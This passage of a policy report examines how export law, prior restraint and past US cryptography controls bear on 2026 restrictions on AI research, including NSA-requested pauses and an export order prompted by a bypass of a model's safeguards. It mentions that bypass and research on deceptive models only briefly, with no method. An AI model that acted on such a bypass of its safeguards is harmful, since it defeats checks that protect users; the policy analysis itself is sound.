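The condition in the second row could cause trouble because the rule refers to review by "a sponsor of research" and the section does not define "sponsor". A company that pays for the project clearly qualifies, but one that only provides access might not. The professor should settle this with the university's export office before she signs.

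Suppose she accepts the fourth clause, and the Indian student later asks at a group meeting which layer gave the best results. The answer is no longer exempt, so if it contains controlled technology, telling him is an export to India. Telling the Chinese researcher is an export to Canada, where he most recently gained permanent residency. Telling the American or the Brazilian is not an export.

Whether the professor needs a licence depends on whether the result is on the Commerce Department's control list and on which country the law treats as its destination. A better lie detector would probably not need one for India or Canada, while a new way of breaking encryption might. But she now has to find out whether she needs one, perhaps before she knows what the result is. A cautious university might keep the Indian student off the project, although he could have worked on the same experiment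 with an open-weight model.

If the developer approves the paper in September, the results regain the exclusion and everyone can discuss them. If it rejects one chapter, that chapter remains subject to export rules for as long as the restriction lasts. Losing the exclusion therefore does the most damage during the project, when the lab most needs to talk about its work.

OpenAI's right to approve METR's report on GPT-5 looks more like the fourth clause than the second. METR would therefore have had trouble relying on the exclusion for unpublished results, though this does not mean it broke any rule.

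According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the June 2026 order to Anthropic required a licence for any foreign user of the two models it covered. Even a well-written contract would not have let the Indian student use them without one. The fundamental research exclusion would not have helped either, because it protects the results of research and the order restricted access to the models used to do it.

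Government review can have a similar effect to company review. If a federal grant gives an agency the right to withhold permission to publish, or bars foreign citizens from taking part, the results qualify for the exclusion only after the researchers have met those conditions. A general reminder that the government may classify information does not count as such a condition. Under an official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), since replaced, presenting a paper from such a grant was not itself subject to export rules, but a researcher who ignored the review she had agreed to could face penalties under other laws.

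### Directive 189

The fundamental research exclusion has a counterpart in presidential policy. In 1985 the Reagan administration, worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities, considered how to control unclassified science and decided mostly not to. National Security Decision Directive 189 says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that if the government needs to control the results of federally funded research, it should classify them, preferably deciding to do so before it awards the grant.

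The directive discourages a category of research that is unclassified but still secret. *Reclaiming the Future* (Aiken, Jensen and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Computing Research Association, warns that a new label such as "sensitive but not classified" would slow the spread of findings, and asks Congress and the president to reaffirm the directive.

No president appears to have revoked National Security Decision Directive 189, the 1985 policy that classification should be the means of controlling federally funded fundamental research when national security requires it. The George W. Bush administration confirmed in 2001 that it was still policy. The directive offers less protection than its reputation suggests. It makes an exception for restrictions in existing statutes, including export law, and it covers only federally funded research, so it would not help an independent evaluator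 who relied on donations. A president could also revoke it at any time.

The NSA's proposals on cryptography would be hard to reconcile with the directive if the agency applied them to federally funded universities. The Jerusalem Post notes that the government often requires clearances for private employees who do sensitive government work, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The proposals so far concern people in the AI industry, whom the directive was not meant to protect.

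### Why the AI Diffusion Rule left open weights alone

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Commerce Department announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It mainly limited exports of advanced chips, but it also introduced the first general American export control on model weights. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and developers would have needed a licence to send the weights to most countries.

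Open weights were exempt partly because the regulations don't cover published material, and weights that anyone can download count as published. The department could have made an exception for weights, as it had for encryption software and files for making guns, but it judged that the benefits of open models currently outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a stronger model.

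Under the rule, a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights privately to one laboratory in India, but not to publish them openly. This distinction makes sense if the rule was meant to protect weights that were still secret. It would have stopped a foreign rival from quietly obtaining a model that nobody else had, while letting the developer decide whether to release it openly.

The rule would have changed little for external researchers doing interpretability on open-weight models. It would have made it harder for a developer to give a foreign university a private copy of a frontier model, which developers rarely did. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. The withdrawal removed the general control on model weights but left the rest of the export system in place, including the authority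 used for the June 2026 order.

### The First Amendment and prior restraint

The First Amendment limits what the US government could do with new powers. Courts presume that a prior restraint, which stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards, is unconstitutional.

In the leading 1971 case, the government asked the courts to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Classification alone had not stopped the newspaper, so the government needed a court order. The Supreme Court refused to grant one by six votes to three. In a concurring opinion, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and later courts have often treated whether such damage is certain as the test.

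Mark and Scher (2025) apply these rules to AI in *Governing AI R&D*. They think a scheme for classifying private AI research would be a classic prior restraint, and that courts would uphold it only with hard evidence of danger. Their legal doubts are more credible because they support such a scheme as policy.

Writing in September 2025, they couldn't point to any demonstration of AI causing destruction. The government has a stronger case now that AI has found weaknesses in widely used encryption. But Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat, according to an Axios article that interstice (2026) reposted as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. That would make it harder to argue that the damage would be "immediate". An injunction would be much easier to justify against a working method for breaking the encryption than against a general paper on how models find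 such methods.

Mark and Scher are more optimistic about licences for releasing models. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not weights. They compare weights to compiled code, which instructs a machine, and they think *Bernstein*, a 1990s encryption case, left compiled code unprotected.

This argument is weakest for the releases that matter most to safety research. Mark and Scher say people do not discuss a model's weights one by one. Interpretability researchers come close to this, and they publish altered models as evidence for their papers. The 56 models in *AuditBench* are meant for other researchers to examine, so they resemble a scientific dataset more than a commercial product. A court could reasonably give such a release more protection than a company's new chatbot.

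If weights are speech, a licensing system would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. It would be hard for a compulsory version of the framework under Executive Order 14409 to provide clear standards, because the benchmark is secret. If a court decided that the system regulated what a model could say, the government would also have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If the system regulated only how models were released, a substantial connection to an important interest would be enough.

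Mark and Scher expect national security to count as a compelling interest. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful dispute resolution to two designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. They infer that courts might accept restrictions on models because of future harms, especially help with biological weapons.

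*Holder* is a less useful precedent for restricting papers because it concerned training for particular foreign terrorist organisations. The Court stressed that people could still speak independently about those groups and their causes. A researcher who posts a paper publicly is not working with a terrorist group, even if one of its members reads it.

Congress would probably have to act before either scheme could begin. The Supreme Court requires clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a major economic or political question, and Mark and Scher think no existing agency has that authorisation for AI research or model releases in general. Even with a new law, an ordinary major regulation can take 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review. Not counting drafting, that totals 210 to 240 days, about twice the four-month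 lag between open and closed models in early 2026. Congress could shorten the process, and rules on military or foreign affairs are exempt from public comment.

### The national-security argument

The government argues that it must be able to stop publication in advance because nobody can withdraw a published method. Punishing the researcher afterwards would not help if thousands of people already had instructions for a dangerous attack. The judge in the *Progressive* case accepted this argument, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could lead to a nuclear war, in which nobody would have any rights left to protect.

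One historical case offers some support for withholding research. Before the United States had a bomb programme, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold results that might help Nazi Germany. According to a history that Mark and Scher quote, the most important of these was probably a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

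That secrecy was voluntary, so it raised no First Amendment problem. It also involved a small number of physicists and one unusually valuable measurement, whereas AI research has far more participants, spread over many countries. The secrecy worked by leaving an error uncorrected. Similarly, if Rao and colleagues had been unable to publish their finding about the length of training answers, other safety researchers could have gone on trusting misleading results.

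The government can also avoid the constitutional question by asking for cooperation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to sources cited in a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats to make private companies suppress someone else's speech. But a company that agrees voluntarily has nothing to challenge, and a researcher who loses access as a result has no obvious right to get it back.

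### Research exports in the EU, the UK and China

The European Union and the United Kingdom also exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research from most technology controls. They define basic research by its purpose, as work that seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and is not mainly directed at a practical goal. The American definition depends more on whether the researchers are free to publish. An unpublished tool for detecting deceptive models might therefore qualify in the United States but not in the EU or the UK, because it has a practical purpose. Even without the exemption, it would need a licence only if it was on the control list, and publishing it would normally remove that requirement under either system.

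Neither the EU nor the UK has a general equivalent of the deemed-export rule. A professor in Berlin can usually discuss controlled technology with an Indian student in the same room, but may need a licence to email it to India. The UK does restrict transfers within the country when someone knows the technology is intended for weapons of mass destruction abroad. It also screens many foreign students and researchers at the visa stage before they can work on certain sensitive subjects.

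China's Export Control Law of 2020 is closer to the American approach because it covers transfers of controlled items from Chinese citizens and organisations to foreign ones. Since 2020, a separate catalogue of export-restricted technologies has included some AI methods for analysing text and recommending content. The American exclusion for fundamental research appears to have no equally explicit counterpart in Chinese law. Chinese developers have steadily released open-weight models, which suggests that official policy has mattered more than the wording of the law.

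## What cryptography controls did to public research, 1977 to 2026

The American government has already used secrecy orders, pre-publication review and export licences to restrict unclassified research in cryptography, the study of codes and how to break them. Governments did almost all work on cryptography until academics began publishing on it in the 1970s. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, tried to slow the academics down. The record now covers nearly 50 years, long enough to compare ciphers (methods of encryption) that outsiders could examine with those they could not.

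### The warning letter and the secrecy orders

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without agreeing on a key beforehand. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a practical public-key system. Mathematicians at the British agency GCHQ had found much the same methods by 1974, but the agency kept them secret until 1997.

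In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' association that organised conferences on cryptography. He warned that publishing or presenting work on encryption might break the export rules for weapons, which then covered cryptography. He did not mention that he worked for the NSA.

Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, were due to speak at an IEEE symposium in October 1977. On the advice of Stanford's lawyer, Hellman presented the students' papers himself, because a long court case would hurt a new researcher more than a tenured professor. MIT held back copies of the RSA paper for several months, although thousands of people had requested them.

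The government prosecuted nobody, and a Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. In 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers advised that using the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing would be unconstitutional. By then Meyer's letter, which had no legal force, had changed who spoke at a conference and when people could read a paper.

The secrecy orders of 1978 did have legal force. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and a group of inventors in Seattle led by Carl Nicolai had applied for one on a voice scrambler. At the NSA's request, the Patent Office used the Invention Secrecy Act to order both to keep their inventions secret. Davida's university protested, and the press took up both cases. The government lifted Davida's order within about two months and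 Nicolai's within six.

These orders were short because the inventors complained publicly. Davida could do so because a chancellor supported him, but an inventor at a defence contractor might have kept quiet. The two cases are therefore a poor guide to how long secrecy orders usually last.

The government could also use research funding to influence publication. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would leave part of his grant proposal for the NSA to fund. He refused the NSA's money because he did not want the agency to have a say in whether he could publish, and the foundation eventually gave way.

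### Voluntary review in the 1980s

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

There seems to be no complete count of the papers the agency reviewed. Accounts from the 1980s suggest that it saw a few hundred at most and asked for changes to a handful. The small number of requests could mean that academic cryptography was mostly harmless, or that researchers with sensitive results didn't submit them.

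Review of this kind did little visible damage to research, but it also gave the NSA little control. The field soon had its own international conferences, where many authors were foreigners with no reason to consult an American agency. Americans who ignored the review scheme faced no penalty. The scheme had largely fallen out of use by the end of the decade.

One of the last well-known cases shows how easily a request not to publish could fail. By 1989 Merkle, then at Xerox, had written a paper proposing ciphers that ran quickly in software. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and the company agreed. A copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet, and nothing happened to him. Within about two years, academics had broken a version of Khafre, one of the ciphers. If the paper had stayed secret, Xerox could have sold the cipher without anyone outside finding the weakness.

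### An attack that stayed secret for 16 years

The academics who broke Khafre used differential cryptanalysis, which compares how a cipher encrypts two similar messages. The government had known about the technique since the 1970s.

Suppose a cipher encrypts one digit at a time, using two secret digits as its key. It adds the first secret digit to the message, looks up the result in a public table, then adds the second secret digit. It keeps only the last digit of every sum. The table is:

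| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

An attacker has the cipher encrypt the messages 2 and 3, and sees the outputs 2 and 6. She doesn't know either secret digit, but she knows the two messages reached neighbouring positions in the table, because adding the same number to both leaves them 1 apart. The second secret digit cancels out when she subtracts one output from the other, so the difference of 4 must come from the table.

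The 7 at position 6 and the 1 at position 7 are the only neighbouring entries that rise by 4 (again keeping only the last digit). The message 2 must therefore have reached position 6, so the first secret digit is 4. The entry there is 7 and the output was 2, so the second secret digit is 5, and she has found the whole key from two messages.

Real ciphers repeat such steps many times, so an attacker can predict the differences only some of the time and needs far more messages. A designer who knows about the attack can also choose tables that make the differences harder to predict.

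IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the US government's standard cipher in 1977. The specification was public, but IBM and the NSA did not explain how they had chosen its tables, and many academics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM disclosed that the company's designers had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. They had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the tables would have revealed the technique, which worked against many other ciphers.

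Eli Biham and Shamir, then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, rediscovered the technique and began publishing it in 1990. Their attack on the full DES was impractical because it needed about 140 trillion messages chosen by the attacker. Their attack on FEAL-8, a cipher from the Japanese telecoms company NTT, needed only about 2,000.

The DES case is good evidence that secret reviewers can be competent and honest. The suspicions about the tables were wrong, and the NSA's involvement had left users better protected against this attack than they knew. But FEAL's designers did not know about the attack, which IBM had understood more than a decade earlier. The secrecy that presumably helped the NSA read foreign messages also left FEAL's customers with a vulnerable cipher.

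Secret review also missed, or at least did not fix, a weakness in DES. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published linear cryptanalysis, which broke DES with about 9 trillion messages that the attacker did not have to choose. The cipher's tables were not designed to resist this attack. Nobody outside the NSA knows whether the agency overlooked it or accepted the risk.

The academics' most accurate criticism of DES was that its 56-bit key was too short. Diffie and Hellman needed only the published specification to argue, in 1977, that a machine could eventually try all 72 quadrillion possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built such a machine for less than $250,000, and it found a key in 56 hours.

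### Skipjack and Clipper

The NSA kept the specification of its next cipher, Skipjack, secret too. The Clinton administration announced in 1993 that Skipjack would run inside the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the government obtain the keys with legal authorisation. To reassure the public, the government invited five outside experts to examine the classified design.

Within a few months, the panel published its conclusion that there was no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Anyone could easily check part of its argument. Skipjack's 80-bit key is 24 bits longer than the DES key, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would be 24 × 1.5 = 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993. But the experts had little time, and on shortcut attacks they relied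 heavily on the NSA's own tests, which readers could not see.

The panel's report covered the cipher but not the key-recovery system, in which Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a serious flaw in 1994, after the NSA supplied a prototype for testing. With each encrypted message, the device sent a block of data containing the message key in a form that only the government could unlock. The receiving device checked the block against a 16-bit checksum and would not work if they did not match.

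A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took Blaze's equipment about 42 minutes on average. The two devices would then communicate normally, while the government's block contained nonsense. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) cites this as a case in which official safeguards created a weakness. That is a little unfair, because the flaw let users escape government access but did not expose their calls. It was still a failure by the government's own standard. Opposition from companies and civil-liberties groups had already made the chip unpopular, and the government later abandoned it.

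The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998. Within months, Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov had an attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds, or repeated steps. The attack was only slightly faster than trying every key, and nobody has published a practical attack on all 32 rounds. The panel had been right that Skipjack was safe to use, but it could not tell the public how small the safety margin was, which the academics worked out for free.

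Blaze found his flaw by experimenting with a sealed device, much as a red team attacks a closed model. Biham's team could attack Skipjack only because it had the cipher's design.

### Open competitions and an ignored warning

The government changed its approach for the successor to DES. In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited people worldwide to submit ciphers and then attack them. Cryptographers found a serious weakness in Magenta, one of the 15 accepted candidates, at the conference where its designers presented it. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard, and the NSA later approved it for top-secret information.

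Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a warning. In 2006 NIST adopted Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption keys depend on. The following year Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft used only the specification to show that whoever chose two of its published constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output.

NIST kept the standard anyway. It acted only after documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Castro notes that the affair damaged confidence in the government's role in setting such standards. The affair also gives cryptographers a concrete reason to doubt an agency that wants to see their discoveries first.

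### The export rules and the courts

Throughout these arguments, the State Department licensed exports of encryption software under the same rules as missiles. In the early 1990s it let companies export ordinary software fairly easily if the encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits, a length that allows about 1.1 trillion keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days using spare time on his institute's computers.

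The rules left most academic papers alone but treated code differently. In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which included printed source code. The department allowed the book but not a floppy disk containing the same code, although anyone abroad could type it in from the book. Karn sued and lost in a federal district court in 1996. The appeals court sent the case back after the government changed the rules, and the case ended without a ruling in his favour.

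Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a graduate student at Berkeley he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he would need a licence to publish it. In 1996 a district judge in California held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed two to one in 1999. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

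Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. He lost in a district court, but in 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

The courts did not give researchers the right to publish whatever code they wanted, though people often cite these cases as if they had. The Supreme Court heard none of them, and the opinion most favourable to researchers no longer has any force as precedent. The cases did make the export rules expensive to defend, at a time when American software companies were also complaining about lost sales.

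In 1996 the government moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department. In January 2000 it let people post encryption source code publicly without a licence if they notified the government, and made most retail products easy to export. Encryption research in universities had grown quickly even before then. The controls mainly held back products and those researchers, like Bernstein, whose results included a working program.

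### How export-grade keys outlived the rules

The greatest harm from the export rules appeared 15 years after most of them had ended. To sell abroad, companies had built web browsers and servers that could use either full-strength encryption or a weak "export-grade" version. Many developers never removed the weak version, because old software might still need it.

In March 2015 a team of academic and industry researchers published FREAK, an attack that exploited this. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a café's wifi, could intercept a browser's request to a website for a secure connection and change it to ask for an export-grade key. A server that still supported such keys would reply with a 512-bit RSA key. Because of a bug, several major browsers accepted the key even though they had not asked for it.

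The attacker then had to factor the 512-bit key, which means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give the number in the key. When the government wrote the rules, only organisations with a lot of computing power could do this. By 2015 it took several hours on rented computers and cost about $100. Many servers used the same key for weeks, so factoring it once could give the attacker access to many connections. Roughly a quarter of secure web servers still supported these keys.

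Logjam followed in May 2015 and used the same method against Diffie–Hellman, a different way of agreeing keys. About 8% of the most popular secure websites were vulnerable. Most of them used one of a few standard prime numbers, so after about a week of preparation for one prime, an attacker could break each connection that used it in about a minute.

Americans were vulnerable too, because a rule meant to weaken encryption for foreigners had left a weakness in the software that everyone used. Nobody in the 1990s could have predicted this harm, which is a reason to doubt any early estimate of a restriction's harm.

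### The pauses of autumn 2026

AI has now led the NSA to intervene in cryptography research again. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, says that Anthropic's work in this area has been on hold since October and Google's stopped in November. OpenAI paused as well. According to VandeHei's Axios article, reposted by interstice, the companies had been in private talks with the administration since the summer. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

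The article also reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. That is a better argument for a pause than the general idea that mathematics can be kept secret, because an adversary that stole a method would not have to discover it.

The NSA now proposes to go further, with security clearances, a first look at significant findings and, according to Geo News, limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses using AI. The clearances would be the strictest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s. Reuters could not establish whether the government intends them as formal requirements or who would enforce them.

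Reports differ on several points:

| Question | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| When did the NSA ask for a pause? | In the week of its public warning on 2 December, according to Wheatley | Weeks earlier, according to Faisal |
| Did all three companies stop? | Yes, according to Reuters' sources in Geo News | Unclear, according to interstice's copy of the Axios article |
| How serious are the weaknesses? | No immediate and widespread threat, in a statement by three federal bodies | A significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, in a notice from the NSA alone |
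| Has the NSA decided on clearances? | It intends to require them, in Wheatley's summary of Reuters | It is considering them, in the Reuters text |

The earlier date for the request is much more likely. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, also reports that Anthropic stopped in October, so it cannot have been responding to an order given in December. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the request came before rumours of a broken cipher spread online in late November. The NSA also asked for any further work to go to a small team that coordinates with it, so "pause" may not mean that everyone stopped.

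According to Constantin (2026), in *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports*, The Information first reported OpenAI's restraint, The New York Times then reported the NSA's request to two companies, and Reuters added Google and the proposed rules. All of this reporting relies on anonymous sources. The joint statement that Anthropic and OpenAI issued on 5 December does not mention a pause.

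The two official descriptions of the threat are harder to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile them either. Both could be accurate, since a weakness might endanger long-lived secrets without being usable yet. But the companies have not named the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot check. Bitcoin owners, for example, do not know whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures.

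### One finding in the open and one withheld

Anthropic handled another set of cryptographic results very differently that month. On 16 November it gave several outside cryptographers its findings on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of NIST's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It published the findings on 30 November, when the cryptographers released their assessment, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG)'s *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic may well have finished the work before its pause began.

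The most striking result was a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. Rumours before publication had suggested a disaster. CIRG concluded that, against the current standards, the attack would need vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. Breaking even the smallest keys would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with about 300 digits.

The group expects the attack to improve, and it recommends the highest security level each application can support and more standards based on different mathematics. Companies can act on this advice now. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) praises the process but notes that announcing CIRG's existence added to the speculation. Two weeks of private review seems a short delay for a reliable public answer.

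The weaknesses in the joint statement have had no such public review. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat. They also say they will move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. These claims are credible, since misleading the public would be very damaging to the companies. But users have to trust the companies, just as they once had to trust the Skipjack panel.

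Withholding is easier to defend here than it was for differential cryptanalysis. The lattice attack is impractical, so publishing it gave attackers nothing they could use, but publishing a usable attack on current encryption could expose data before anyone had time to switch. The companies have also told the public how to respond, whereas IBM's silence in the 1970s gave the designers of FEAL no warning. None of the proposed rules, as reported, has an end date, even though the reason for secrecy should weaken once most important systems have switched. Recordings of old encrypted messages will remain vulnerable even then.

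### Who should control the research

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees code-breaking work and when. In remarks quoted by Geo News, he called code-breaking a "huge national security issue." He also called encryption a bit of a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong, so his argument gives little support to similar control over research on topics such as deceptive models.

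Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that discoverers should sometimes wait before revealing a weakness in systems people use. She also welcomes closer cooperation with security agencies, but she opposes slowing the research itself, because adversaries can make the same discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. Still, her distinction between disclosure and research fits the history well, since Blaze and Biham could find flaws only because they were free to look for them.

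The joint statement cites Goldwasser on this point, which is interesting from two companies that have reportedly stopped the research at the government's request.

In an article for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, Castro argues that limits on finding weaknesses would leave American consumers, businesses and government more exposed. This is persuasive if the people the rules stop would have reported what they found. But it does not address the risk that a company finds a weakness, stores the details badly and has them stolen, which could leave everyone worse off than if the company had never looked.

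The independent security expert Christopher Soghoian thinks the rules would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. Geo News reports an estimate that China's models are only 90 days behind American ones. The pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, about two-thirds of the estimated lead. That comparison is rough because a lead in general ability may not be a lead in cryptography. Chinese companies also might not know which problems to work on, although everyone now knows from the public warnings that there is something to find.

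A clearance rule would affect foreigners most. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Many who improved public cryptography were foreign, including Biham, Matsui, Daemen and Rijmen. Because they worked abroad, a rule for staff at American companies would not have covered them. Their successors could still lose a useful tool, because Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used encryption.

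Reviewers, like attackers, need AI models. CIRG used them to help optimise Anthropic's lattice attack and estimate its cost, and the public knows the attack is impractical because of that estimate. A safeguard that blocked all such requests would also block the next assessment of this kind. Approved accounts for established cryptographers would solve most of the problem, but they would exclude unknown students with good ideas.

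### From ciphers to AI models

The clearest lesson for AI is that junior researchers bear the risk of a vague rule. In 1977 two students gave up presenting their own papers because of a letter with no legal force. Many AI safety researchers are in the same position, working on short fellowships without a university lawyer. A rule that exempted safety research but defined it poorly might still make them choose another subject.

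The 1980s review scheme changed few papers, partly because authors could ignore it, so it is a less useful guide to what compulsory review would do. Prepublication review with the power to stop publication would be closer to the secrecy orders, which halted work until the inventors found influential supporters.

Open review is harder to transfer from ciphers to closed models. A cipher's designer can publish everything except the key, which is short, random and easy to replace. In the toy cipher, the attacker needed only the public table and two encrypted messages to recover the key, and any reader can repeat her reasoning. A closed model can't be divided this way, because the weights a white-box auditor needs to examine are also the product, and anyone who obtains them can misuse the model. Even if a developer published the full architecture and training method, outsiders could not check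 what the model had learned.

A closed model is more like the Clipper device. Blaze showed that a capable outsider can find a serious flaw in a sealed system, but he knew how the checksum worked and could make tens of thousands of attempts without losing access. Red teams that attack closed models often have neither advantage.

Claims about a model's behavior are also harder to prove than claims about a cipher. A cryptographer can prove she has broken a cipher by decrypting a message that someone else encrypted. A claim that a model deceives its users usually rests on a rate that depends on the test questions, as the gap between 20% and 6% in the emergent misalignment study showed. Secret review therefore leaves more room for error in AI, because fewer people can question how the reviewers measured that rate.

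CIRG also asks AI companies to report which ciphers they attacked without success and how much effort they spent. The same kind of reporting would be useful in model evaluations, where a report that testers found nothing means little unless readers know how hard they tried. Companies could do this without releasing weights, but readers would still have to trust their account of the effort.

This is much less of a problem with open-weight models such as Llama, because outsiders can test published claims about them independently, as Shumow and Ferguson did with the random-number standard.

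## Export rules on vulnerability research: the 2013 controls and the June 2026 order

Export law has also affected people who look for weaknesses in ordinary software. Their work closely resembles red-teaming AI models, because they try to make a program fail and then report the flaw, usually privately, to whoever can fix it. In 2013, 41 countries agreed to a control that made some of those private reports legally risky. In June 2026, the US government applied export law to AI models themselves. It cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards.

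### The 2013 control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among countries including the United States, Japan and most of the EU. Its members agree on a list of weapons and sensitive technologies, and each controls exports of the listed items under its own law. In December 2013 they added tools related to "intrusion software" to the list, mainly because European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

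The members defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either takes or alters data or makes a program follow outside instructions. They controlled the systems for creating, delivering or operating such software and the technology for developing it, but did not control the software directly.

Commercial spyware fits this description, but so does a lot of security research. Researchers often prove that a flaw is serious by writing an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. Many exploits meet the definition of intrusion software, so an explanation of how to write one could count as controlled technology.

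Read literally, the control made it easier to publish a software flaw than to report it privately, even though publishing is more dangerous. Suppose a researcher in Boston found a flaw in a German company's email program. The control would not apply if she posted her exploit and explanation on a public website, because it exempted published information. But she might need an export licence to send them privately to the company so that it could fix the flaw before attackers heard about it.

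That reading never applied to American researchers. In May 2015 BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, published a draft rule that would have required export licences for every country except Canada. The bureau planned to refuse most applications for tools that exploited previously unknown flaws. Officials said that merely reporting a flaw would not need a licence, although instructions for exploiting it might. The bureau received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google predicted it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands.

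BIS gave up the draft, and in 2016 the US government agreed to renegotiate the control itself. One of the government's technical experts was Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first programme of rewards for people who report flaws. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the 2013 wording accidentally covered disclosure of flaws and responses to attacks, and threatened catastrophic delays. The rule never took effect in the United States, so these delays, like Google's thousands of licences, remained predictions there.

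The control caused some documented harm in countries that had already adopted it. Japan was one of them, and Tokyo hosted Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in which hackers won prizes for breaking into phones and the sponsor passed the flaws to the manufacturers. In September 2015 the sponsor, Hewlett-Packard, withdrew because the export rules were difficult to comply with. The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, said the company had spent more than $1 million on legal advice. He held a smaller event anyway, where a Chinese researcher demonstrated a serious flaw in Chrome for Android.

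The Tokyo contest had a sponsor again the following year, after Trend Micro bought the unit that ran it. Japan's control was still in force, so Hewlett-Packard's lawyers may have been more cautious than the rule required, but the contest still lost its sponsor for a year.

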